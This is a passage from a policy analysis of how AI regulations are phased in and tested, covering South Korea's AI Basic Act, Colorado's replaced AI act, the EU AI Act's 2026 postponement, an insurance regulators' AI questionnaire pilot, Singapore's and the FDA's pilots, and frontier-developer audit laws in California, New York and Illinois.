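Companies asked South Korea for a moratorium on the duties in its AI Basic Act. The government refused in September 2025 and offered a grace period on fines instead, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*. The act took effect in January 2026. It covers testing, but its duties also include telling users in advance that they are dealing with AI and watermarking generated content.

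The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 (Park, 2026), which is small for a large company. The ministry has also suspended most investigations, but it still learns something from a support desk for businesses (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*). Questions to the desk can show that a rule is confusing, but they are unlikely to reveal a rule that is clear but useless, because a company that finds a duty easy to meet has no reason to call.

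South Korea's ministry also planned a task force to review the act and its guidelines continuously from February 2026, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. The ministry can revise the guidelines itself, but only the legislature can change the act. The grace period runs until at least January 2027. To find faults in the rules before then, the ministry could investigate a random sample of companies and promise not to fine them.

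### Colorado's repeal

Colorado never put its original rules into practice. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies would also have needed risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. The governor signed the Act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on the changes, so they postponed the Act to June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The EU has also postponed some of its AI rules.

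On 14 May 2026, weeks before the new effective date, Colorado's governor signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI act. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will never take effect. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps duties to inform consumers and preserve records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

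Legislators were free to change the method. No company had yet completed an assessment under the act, so there was little to defend, but there were also no results to learn from. Critics could point to ambiguities in the text, but nobody could know whether the assessments would have caught discriminatory systems or merely produced paperwork. A year of assessments without penalties, or a trial with a few volunteers, would have given legislators some evidence before they abolished the requirement.

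The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI may delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules to file that request. Companies may therefore have to comply with the new law from January, before the state can enforce it.

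## The EU AI Act: duties phased in, then postponed

The European Union began applying its AI Act on schedule, unlike Colorado, which repealed its act before any company had to comply. The EU then postponed the part that relies most on testing. It had planned from the start to phase in the act's duties, with most of the tests last, so the act offers some evidence of what a government learns from the early stages.

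### The original timetable

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but each type of duty had a later starting date. From 2 February 2025 it banned certain practices, such as social scoring, and required companies to ensure their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. From 2 August 2025 it covered general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, but the European Commission could not fine their developers until a year later.

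The duties for high-risk systems were to come last. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the act lists its use, such as hiring or biometric identification. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and robust.

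| Duty | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test programme) in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

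A ban on social scoring involves no testing, so officials could enforce it for years without learning to measure a hiring program's robustness.

### The missing standards

The act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but it does not set numerical thresholds or prescribe tests. This is normal in EU product law. Lawmakers define the essential requirements, and standards bodies and industry experts turn them into harmonised standards, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains. Providers may use other methods, but only providers that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law. This presumption begins once the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

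In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

The 2026 amendment mentions the delay without explaining it, but one likely cause is the amount of work. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) counted 25 unfinished items in the responsible committee's work programme, alongside 15 published standards, some of them international standards that Europe had adopted. The Commission also wanted the standards to consist mainly of a few requirements for all kinds of AI systems and sectors. It is hard to agree on a requirement that fits both a program that ranks CVs and one that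 reads X-rays, and such a requirement may be too general for a tester to know what to measure.

A quality management standard covers a company's procedures, such as who approves a release. Experts can probably agree on such a standard more easily than on a robustness test, but faults in procedural rules are also harder to find.

The act is even vaguer about general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) notes that the act gives little guidance beyond this phrase. The act doesn't specify which abilities to test, how many attempts and tokens to allow, or what result should cause alarm. AISI found that the token limit alone can change a score greatly, so two developers could both follow the law and report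 very different results for similar models.

The two halves of the phrase are also hard to satisfy together. A protocol usually becomes standard after many people have used it for some time, and by then it may no longer be state of the art. The coding test SWE-bench Verified went from launch to withdrawal in less time than CEN and CENELEC were given to meet their first deadline.

El Filali and Bedar think regulators deliberately left out the details because precise rules would soon be obsolete. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of compliance. The lack of a presumption is a drawback for developers who want certainty, but it makes a bad method in the code easier to replace. The amendment removed the Commission's power to give the code general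 legal validity across the EU, and the act still requires the Commission to evaluate the code regularly.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

During 2025 the Commission consulted companies and other interested parties, and heard that the standards, the national authorities and the bodies that would assess systems were not ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal of 19 November, would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on the support available:

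1. The Commission would decide that there was enough support for companies. This could include harmonised standards, common specifications (a substitute that the Commission adopts itself) or guidelines.
2. The duties for Annex III uses would begin six months after that decision, and those for Annex I products 12 months after it.
3. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

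Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept the final dates and dropped the condition. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Parliament's vote of 16 June replaced amendments from March and matches the final act, according to the European Parliament (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

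Because the backstops became the starting dates, a conditional start could have come earlier than the fixed one but not later. To bring the Annex III duties forward, the Commission would have had to confirm the support before 2 June 2027. If there was a 40 per cent chance that it could do so in time for the duties to start six months early, dropping the condition gave up an expected 2.4 months of protection but let every provider know its deadline.

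The case for a conditional start is that nobody should have to comply before knowing how. A provider that must act before a standard exists has to devise its own method, and may have to pay to change it if the standard requires something else. Without a backstop, however, whoever controls the condition can influence when the duties start. Some of the experts who write standards work for companies that the duties will cover, and slow work on their part would have postponed the law.

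The argument for a fixed start date is that companies can plan for it. Under the Commission's version, a company with an Annex III system might have had only six months' notice. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, said the new rules would bring greater legal certainty, according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*. Under the adopted text, the Commission should have the support ready "in due time", but the duties are now due to start on the fixed date even if the standards and support are not ready. The original date was also fixed, and legislators abandoned it when the standards were late. If the standards are late again, there will be pressure for another postponement, as happened with the Medical Device Regulation.

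Neither version made the start of the duties depend on whether the testing methods work. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reprints the Commission's wording, which required the Commission only to confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that guidance might have been enough. The Commission could have checked the methods by having two laboratories apply each draft standard to the same systems, then comparing their verdicts with each other and with how the systems performed in use.

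The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, writing that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Within seven months, Parliament and the Council had chosen a different option from the one the Commission proposed.

### Objections to the delay

Civil-society groups, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the Commission's wider digital package as a rollback of existing protections. The objection to delaying the high-risk rules is that people will go without safeguards they had been promised. If a biased program rejects someone for a job in early 2027, the act will not yet have required the provider to check the program's data or manage its risks, though it would have under the original timetable.

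The Commission answered that the amendment would not change the act's effect on fundamental rights, because it altered neither the range of regulated systems nor the substance of the requirements. This responds to critics who feared weaker rules, but it does not address the 16 months in which the Annex III rules will not apply. Parliament and the Council did add some protection by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

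Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased to have more time. But some people who think the act is too strict were also disappointed. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* casts doubt on whether time will help providers of AI agents much, because agents carry risks that the planned standards do not cover. These providers would still have to write their own technical specifications, without the presumption of conformity.

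### What the early stages have taught

The amendment's introduction states that experience with the duties already in force can guide the rest. It describes mostly administrative problems, such as late standards, missing authorities and higher costs than expected. None of its 47 recitals (numbered paragraphs giving the reasons for the law) reports whether any evaluation method measured what it was supposed to.

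The early stages did lead to one correction. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They complained that a single strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones. The amended act requires them only to take measures that support their staff's learning. American audits of financial controls were also corrected early, and there too the companies paying for excessive work had a reason to speak up. If the EU duty had been too weak, the consultations would probably not have revealed it.

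A rollout stage produces evidence about a test only if people run the test and someone keeps the results. The extra 16 months before the Annex III duties begin could pass without producing any. The EU could have kept the August 2026 date and suspended the penalties, much like the report-only period for cars' on-road emissions. Without standards, providers would have used many different methods, and their results would have been hard to compare. Some would have paid for work they later had to repeat. But the people writing the standards could have seen which methods gave contradictory results for the same kind of system.

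The duties for general-purpose models are closer to a stage of this kind. Developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them since August 2025, but for the first year they could not be fined for failing to do so. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, which is too short to judge enforcement. The developers' results are hard to compare because there is no common protocol. The Commission had gone 14 months without requesting a standard for these evaluations, so any lessons it has learned from them have not yet become a shared method.

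The amendment could help officials learn more. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, stronger oversight of products that a company or group builds on its own models. The office may order a company to keep data and to give it access to a system, and it may appoint independent experts and auditors. These experts could provide the independent check that the act otherwise lacks, but only if they ran tests of a different design. The Commission estimated that the office's new tasks, including running its own sandbox, would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

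### Regulatory sandboxes

The closest thing in the act to a pilot is the regulatory sandbox, where a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before selling it, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The company may also test the system in real conditions.

Under the original timetable, the deadline for opening the sandboxes was the day the Annex III duties began, so a country that waited until the deadline would have learned nothing from its sandbox in advance. The amendment postponed the sandbox deadline by a year and the duties by 16 months, leaving four months between them. Authorities could try a draft standard on a few systems in that time, but a committee would be unlikely to rewrite it. They will have a year before the duties for Annex I products begin. The AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox, but the Commission planned this only from 2028, after the Annex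 III duties start.

Sandboxes are meant to improve products and help companies, especially small ones, reach the market. If a system does badly in a test, its developer will normally change the system, and nobody may ask whether the test was wrong. To learn about the test, the authorities would have to use two methods on each system and investigate every case where the verdicts differed. If the two methods disagree about 10 per cent of systems, a trial with only 30 systems has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one disagreement (1 − 0.9³⁰). As in other pilots, the companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't.

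The act also allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The amendment extends this option from Annex III uses to many Annex I products. These trials could show how systems perform with actual users, and the authorities could compare that performance with the systems' assessments under the draft standards.

### How a faulty standard could spread

If the remaining standards are published in mid-2027, they will come into general use within about six months. The postponement will have given the committee more time to write them, but no one will have had to test them first. Most providers of Annex III systems will then assess their own products, and only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body.

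Manufacturers of some Annex I products can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. A fault in those standards would then be harder to notice, because there would be no outside assessor to question the result.

Other rules will build on the same standards. The amendment requires the Commission to request joint standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another product law, and these should be based on the AI Act's own standards. The amendment also moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into its own law, but machinery makers may use the AI Act's standards until the machinery law has some. Sharing standards saves companies from doing the same work twice, but a committee correcting a faulty test of robustness might have to correct the standards for several kinds of products, each with its own manufacturers and assessors.

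The amendment tries to avoid a shortage of assessors. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can apply once for approval under both the AI Act and the law covering those products. They may start assessing AI in those products before they have full approval under the AI Act, as long as they apply by 28 January 2028, six months before the Annex I duties begin.

### Systems already on the market

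The high-risk duties do not cover a system that was on the market before they began, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment, a provider that has lawfully sold even one copy by the starting date can go on selling the same type and model without further certification.

Suppose a company launches a program that ranks CVs in November 2027. It can sell the unchanged program to new customers in 2030 without ever assessing it under the act. A competitor that launches an identical program in January 2028 must comply first. Under the original timetable, systems launched during the extra 16 months would have needed an assessment, but because of the postponement, many may never have one.

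The exemption spreads the work of assessment over several years and spares companies from withdrawing products they launched under the old rules. But it also rewards companies for rushing products to market before the deadline, as happened before the EU introduced its new laboratory test for cars.

The exemption ends when a system's design changes significantly. This should limit it, because AI developers update their products more often than car makers do, but it also gives developers a reason to delay improvements or describe them as minor. The exemption's reach will depend largely on whether the authorities treat replacing a program's underlying language model as a significant change. Delay helps less with systems meant for public authorities, because their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes. The bans apply to both old and new systems.

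Exempt systems could help expose a faulty standard. If hiring programs that passed an assessment drew as many justified complaints of discrimination as exempt ones, the assessment might not be working. The comparison would be rough, because older programs differ from newer ones in other ways. It would also require a list of the exempt systems, but the exemption frees their providers from the act's duty to register them. A short compulsory form giving each system's name, purpose and launch date would make the comparison possible.

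## Pilots of AI assessments before they become binding

American insurance regulators have run a pilot to improve an assessment, whereas the EU designed its sandboxes to improve AI products. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states' insurance regulators coordinate, wrote a questionnaire about insurers' use of AI, and 12 states began trying it out in March 2026. Singapore had already piloted an assessment for generative AI applications, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had piloted one for companies that make medical software.

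### The four exhibits

State examiners already inspect insurers' finances and their treatment of customers. The questionnaire gives them extra questions about AI, in four parts called exhibits. This is how they stand in version 5.0, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*:

- Exhibit A: the insurer counts its AI systems in each of 13 areas, such as marketing, pricing and claims. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers or could have a material effect on its finances.
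- Exhibit B: the insurer explains who is responsible for AI, how it tests its systems and how it oversees those it buys. The regulator can request a narrative or a completed checklist.
- Exhibit C: for each high-risk model, the insurer gives the purpose, the known limits, the date of the last test and any action that authorities have taken over its use.
- Exhibit D: the insurer goes through 25 types of data, from aerial images to medical records, and explains how its models use each one and who supplied it.

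An examiner may start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for low-risk work. An insurer that uses AI only to sort incoming mail might not have to answer any more questions, while one whose model recommends rejecting claims could get questions from all four exhibits.

Nobody tests the insurer's models as part of the assessment. In Exhibit C, for instance, the insurer describes how it checked a model for unfair discrimination, but the examiner does not repeat the check. The assessment has no score or pass mark, and an insurer that ran a poor test can still answer every question truthfully.

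### Objections to the trial

The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) supported the plan to run a pilot and then revise the questionnaire. Hilton's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* reported in December 2025 that insurers' trade groups were much less keen. They objected that companies would have to take part, that regulators might penalise them for what the pilot revealed, and that the questionnaire was not ready for a trial. *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*, a law-firm commentary on JD Supra, also concluded from the industry's feedback that the pilot might need more preparation.

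The trade groups were largely right about compulsion. Regulators do not have to use the questionnaire, according to *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025), but an insurer under examination usually cannot refuse to answer. However, compulsion avoids the bias that comes from relying on volunteers.

Regulators offered insurers confidentiality but no protection from penalties. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the project plan, left states free to take other regulatory action on AI during the pilot. In March, David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked whether companies' answers would stay confidential. The commissioners of Pennsylvania and Iowa replied that they would use the questionnaire under powers that guarantee confidentiality, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026). Confidentiality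 keeps an insurer's answers from its competitors and customers, but not from the regulator. The states might have received franker answers if they had promised not to fine insurers for problems they disclosed and corrected.

As for readiness, Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs NAIC's working group on AI, said in February that the questionnaire was still a draft and open to edits (minutes in NAIC 2026). In March he said that its scope was intentionally broad and that the pilot might narrow it. This is a fair answer, since a pilot is meant to find defects. But if the wording is unclear, participants will spend much of the pilot finding that out. The lessons states had reported by June included the need to clarify some questions and definitions.

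### How the states used it

The original plan listed ten states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. Each state chose from the insurers based there. Most picked between one and ten companies, and two picked more than ten. If each of the other ten states chose at least one, the pilot covered at least 32 companies. Life insurers and property and casualty insurers each outnumbered health insurers.

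Some states added the questionnaire to an examination they had already planned, some sent it out separately, and some combined the two. In June, a few had not sent it yet because they were waiting for an examination to begin, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). Each state could change questions or add its own. Officials met almost weekly to compare experiences, and Nicole Crockett of Florida said this collaboration made the pilot effective.

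This freedom let the states try the questionnaire in several settings, but it makes their results hard to compare. Suppose insurers in one state report twice as many high-risk models as insurers in another. They may really have more such models, the second state may have reworded the question, or its insurers may have answered more cautiously because they were under formal examination. With so few companies in most states, nobody could tell which explanation was right.

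Each state could have run a good experiment with the two forms of Exhibit B by randomly assigning insurers to the checklist or the narrative, then recording which form led examiners to more problems they could confirm. Instead, regulators were free to choose the form, and they may have chosen the narrative for the insurers that already worried them.

### What changed in version 5.0

Version 4.0 entered the pilot in March. NAIC presented version 5.0 at the end of August, a month before the pilot was due to end. By then the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" had become the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement"; NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) gives both names. The new name fits text staff added to stress that the document supplements examiners' existing handbooks, which determine who receives the questions.

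The table compares version 5.0 with a draft from February 2026, a few weeks before the pilot began.

| Part | February draft | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit A, areas of business | 15 | 13 |
| Exhibit A, counts of models | All types together | Separate counts for generalized linear models, generative or agentic AI, and other models |
| Exhibit A, list of models | Not an explicit request | Explicit request, with the insurer's risk rating for each model |
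| "Material financial impact" | Tied to legal limits on debt and financial obligations | Tied to a threshold that the regulator or the insurer sets |
| Exhibit B, testing | Describe the tests | Also state whether the testers are independent of the developers |
| Exhibit B, new questions | – | How the insurer can explain a model's decisions, how it defines "material", and how it tests vendors' systems |
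| Exhibit C | 13 questions | 15, including whether the insurer can modify a model it bought |
| Exhibit D | 24 types of data | 25, with requests for reasonable accommodations added |

Some of these changes clearly came from the pilot. In June, Coral Manning, a Wisconsin regulator, told the working group that the definitions and materiality language needed tightening, and version 5.0 revised both. In NAIC's summary (2026), staff attribute changes to Exhibits B and C to pilot feedback. They also explain that companies often received several exhibits at once because the pilot was a field test, so they added an example of when an examiner should ask for less.

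Other changes match requests from the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade group with 275 member companies. It wrote to the working group in July, drawing on its members' experience with version 4.0.

| ACLI's request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Remove legal and compliance work from Exhibit A | Removed |
| Remove or narrow the category for services to agents and brokers | Removed |
| Limit "other" areas to those that could affect consumers or the insurer's finances | Limited, in nearly the same words |
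| Define "AI model" | Defined, in different words |
| State that answers are confidential | Stated, subject to each state's law |
| Define the "insurance regulatory standards" mentioned in other definitions | Not defined |
| Exclude generalized linear models | Included, but counted separately |
| Drop Exhibit D or limit it to high-risk systems | Kept, without that limit |

The regulators accepted most of the letter's requests to clarify or trim the questionnaire but rejected the two that would have shortened it most. Other companies and groups had also commented, so a match between a request and a change does not prove that the letter caused the change.

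The dispute over generalized linear models was about substance as well as length. Insurers have long used these models to set prices. In a typical one, each fact about a driver, such as age or type of car, raises or lowers the premium by a fixed percentage. ACLI argued that such models are transparent and that regulators already review them. It cited the EU's insurance authority, which had concluded that the risks come mainly from how companies govern and use the models rather than from the type of model. NAIC replied in version 5.0 that the models can still discriminate unfairly. A formula that adds 10 per cent to premiums in certain postcodes is easy to read, but it may still charge one ethnic group more than another for the same risk. An examiner can count these models separately and set them aside when they are not relevant.

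Version 5.0 mostly spelled out what the questionnaire already covered, since the February draft had defined machine learning as a kind of AI. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* presented the new version as broadening the pilot.

### The planned vote

After 30 days of comments on version 5.0, NAIC planned to publish version 6.0 in October for another 14 days of comments, and then consider version 7.0 for adoption at its autumn meeting. The meeting was scheduled for 14 to 17 November in Dallas, according to *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026). NAIC's papers from August and September give the plan for the vote but not its result, so adoption remains unconfirmed.

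The timetable left NAIC little time to respond to a surprising result. The survey of participating companies closed on 30 September, about six weeks before the meeting, and NAIC acknowledged that some states might not have finished by then. It had aimed for a November adoption since before the pilot began, and did not specify in its published plan any result that would lead it to abandon the questionnaire. But NAIC intended to keep applying what the states learned to later versions. The questionnaire is optional for states, and the working group had rewritten it within six months without needing a court or a legislature, whereas Gujarat needed six years to reform its pollution audits.

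### Unclear questions and missed problems

The states had five aims for the pilot. They wanted to learn whether the questionnaire helped insurers explain how they govern AI, and whether it helped regulators understand what insurers were doing. They also wanted to improve the questionnaire, prepare recommendations for future examinations, and identify what training regulators needed. They did not aim to find out whether the questionnaire overlooks harmful AI systems.

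The feedback came from insurers and from the officials who used the questionnaire. As with the American audits of financial controls, companies had reason to complain about wasted staff time but not about faults the questions missed.

Exhibit C has a weakness because each insurer sets its own criteria for a high-risk model. An insurer that rates a faulty claims model as low-risk may never have to describe it in detail. The new list of models in Exhibit A should help, since an examiner can see the rating and challenge it. But the insurer compiles that list, and the examiner still needs a reason to suspect the rating is wrong.

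Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that two companies can have the same AI policy but govern AI very differently in practice. The answer he hears most consistently is that a human is in the loop, but he usually hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation. He suggested asking for an example in which a person challenged a system's result, changed it or stopped the process. Version 5.0 requires insurers to say whether a human is involved in decisions that affect consumers, but not to give such an example.

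Before the pilot, commenters had also suggested that the questionnaire require end-to-end testing of automated processes as well as checks on individual models. For instance, a model may read a medical record correctly, but the next program may attach the result to the wrong claim. Under Version 5.0, insurers still only have to describe the tests they run. NAIC did not need a pilot to consider this gap, and six months of feedback on wording did not close it.

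To find problems that the questionnaire misses, examiners have to look at companies whose answers seem satisfactory. Suppose 40 insurers take part and eight of them have a model that wrongly rejects claims. The questionnaire flags five of the eight and no other insurers. If examiners investigate only those five, they find a problem every time and may conclude that the questionnaire works well. The other three are among the 35 insurers it did not flag. If examiners pick ten of the 35 at random and review a sample of each one's rejected claims thoroughly enough to recognise the fault, they have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. If they pick 20, the chance is 93 per cent.

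Examiners in states that used the questionnaire during a formal examination could have compared an insurer's answers with its claims files and customer complaints. If they did so and pooled the results, NAIC would have some evidence about the questionnaire's validity. The published plan did not require this, and the lessons NAIC reported up to August concern wording, cooperation between states and the range of AI that insurers use.

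The pilot was therefore a good way to find questions that were unclear, burdensome or redundant. It would reveal a missed problem only if an examiner happened to find one during other work. Of the features that make a pilot informative, it had a fairly wide range of participants but no comparison group, independent check or decision rule.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot came closer to examining the test methods, because its participants tested real products. The Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a body set up by the Singapore government, launched it in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms and published the findings in May. Participation was voluntary, and no organisation could fail.

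The first finding was that the risks worth testing depend on how an organisation uses its system. A hospital that uses AI to summarise medical records has to worry about omissions, while a bank's chatbot may be more likely to give unauthorised advice. Testers therefore had to spend time deciding what to measure. They also rarely found suitable test data, so they had to create realistic questions, unusual cases and deliberate attacks.

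Another lesson was that checking only the final output may not be enough. Many applications search a company's documents and then write an answer from what they find. A tester who examines both steps can tell which one caused a wrong answer.

The participants also learned to be careful when one language model grades another's answers. Testers need automated graders because people cannot grade everything by hand, but they have to compare a sample of the grades with human judgements. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the grader flags 80 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 16 harmful answers and 49 harmless ones, so about three quarters of the answers it flags will be harmless, and it will miss four harmful ones.

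A questionnaire about governance could not have produced these findings about methods. But the pilot paired each organisation with one testing firm, so it could not show whether a second firm would have reached the same verdict. Instead of turning the pilot into a mandate, Singapore opened a continuing programme in July 2025, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which other organisations can have their applications tested.

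### The FDA's precertification pilot

The FDA used a pilot to try assessing companies instead of individual products. It normally reviews each medical software product under a system designed for physical devices, but developers may update their software every few weeks. In 2017 it proposed to "precertify" companies that showed a good record on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a proactive culture. A precertified company could then release lower-risk software with a shorter review or none, and the FDA would monitor how the software performed in use.

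More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They ranged from a small non-profit to some of the world's largest companies, but all had volunteered to have their own quality appraised.

Under the FDA's test plan for 2019, staff would appraise a company, carry out a shortened review of a product, and check whether this gave them as good a basis for judging safety and effectiveness as the ordinary review. This design was better than the insurance pilot's because a second assessment could contradict the first, but it would not have revealed faults that both reviews shared.

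The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it could not implement the approach without new legislation. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith had questioned the agency's legal authority as early as 2018. During the pilot, the agency had to fit precertification into an existing approval route for new types of lower-risk device, and few of the participants' products could use that route. It also could not require companies to supply all the information the method needed.

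The FDA kept its pilot within legal limits and avoided the kind of lawsuit that stopped the SEC's fee pilot. But those limits also left it with too few cases to show whether a company's good practices predict safe products. If Congress had first authorised a temporary trial on a larger and more varied group of companies, the agency could have answered that question before asking for a permanent change in the law.

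## Audits of frontier AI developers in the United States

The FDA ran a pilot but lacked the power to turn it into a mandate. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The state did not run a pilot first. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026.

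### Safety plans before audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, were the first state laws to regulate frontier developers. They require large developers to publish a safety plan explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It closely tracks the other two laws but adds an audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table draws mainly on a comparison in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

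| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Revenue above which a developer counts as large | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
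| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York also requires a computing cost above $100 million. In Illinois, only large developers must publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, so a start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue could train such a model without doing either.

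Legislators in California and New York had also considered requiring audits. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. Neither state's law has an equivalent of the Illinois audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

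Together, the three laws phase in a mandate duty by duty and state by state, although nobody planned it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from companies' own disclosures to independent verification. But researchers will learn little from the state-by-state phasing, because the same few companies do business in all three states. If every large developer has customers in Illinois, there will be no unaudited developers to compare with the audited ones.

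### What the Illinois auditor checks

SB 315 is formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the act, which requires a large developer to:

- publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must cover ten subjects, including the capabilities that the developer considers dangerous, its safeguards, its protection against theft and its use of outside assessors;
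- review the plan every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and their results;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance with the plan.

The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The auditor must report how it worked, what information it reviewed and where the developer did not meet its duties. The audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections of the act.

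Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other materials they reasonably need. The developer may make them read confidential material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention access to the models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there, and nobody is assigned to recheck part of the auditor's work.

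Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act entitles the state to no more than a redacted copy, so officials may not see the passages they would need to judge the auditor's method. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own safety plan faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

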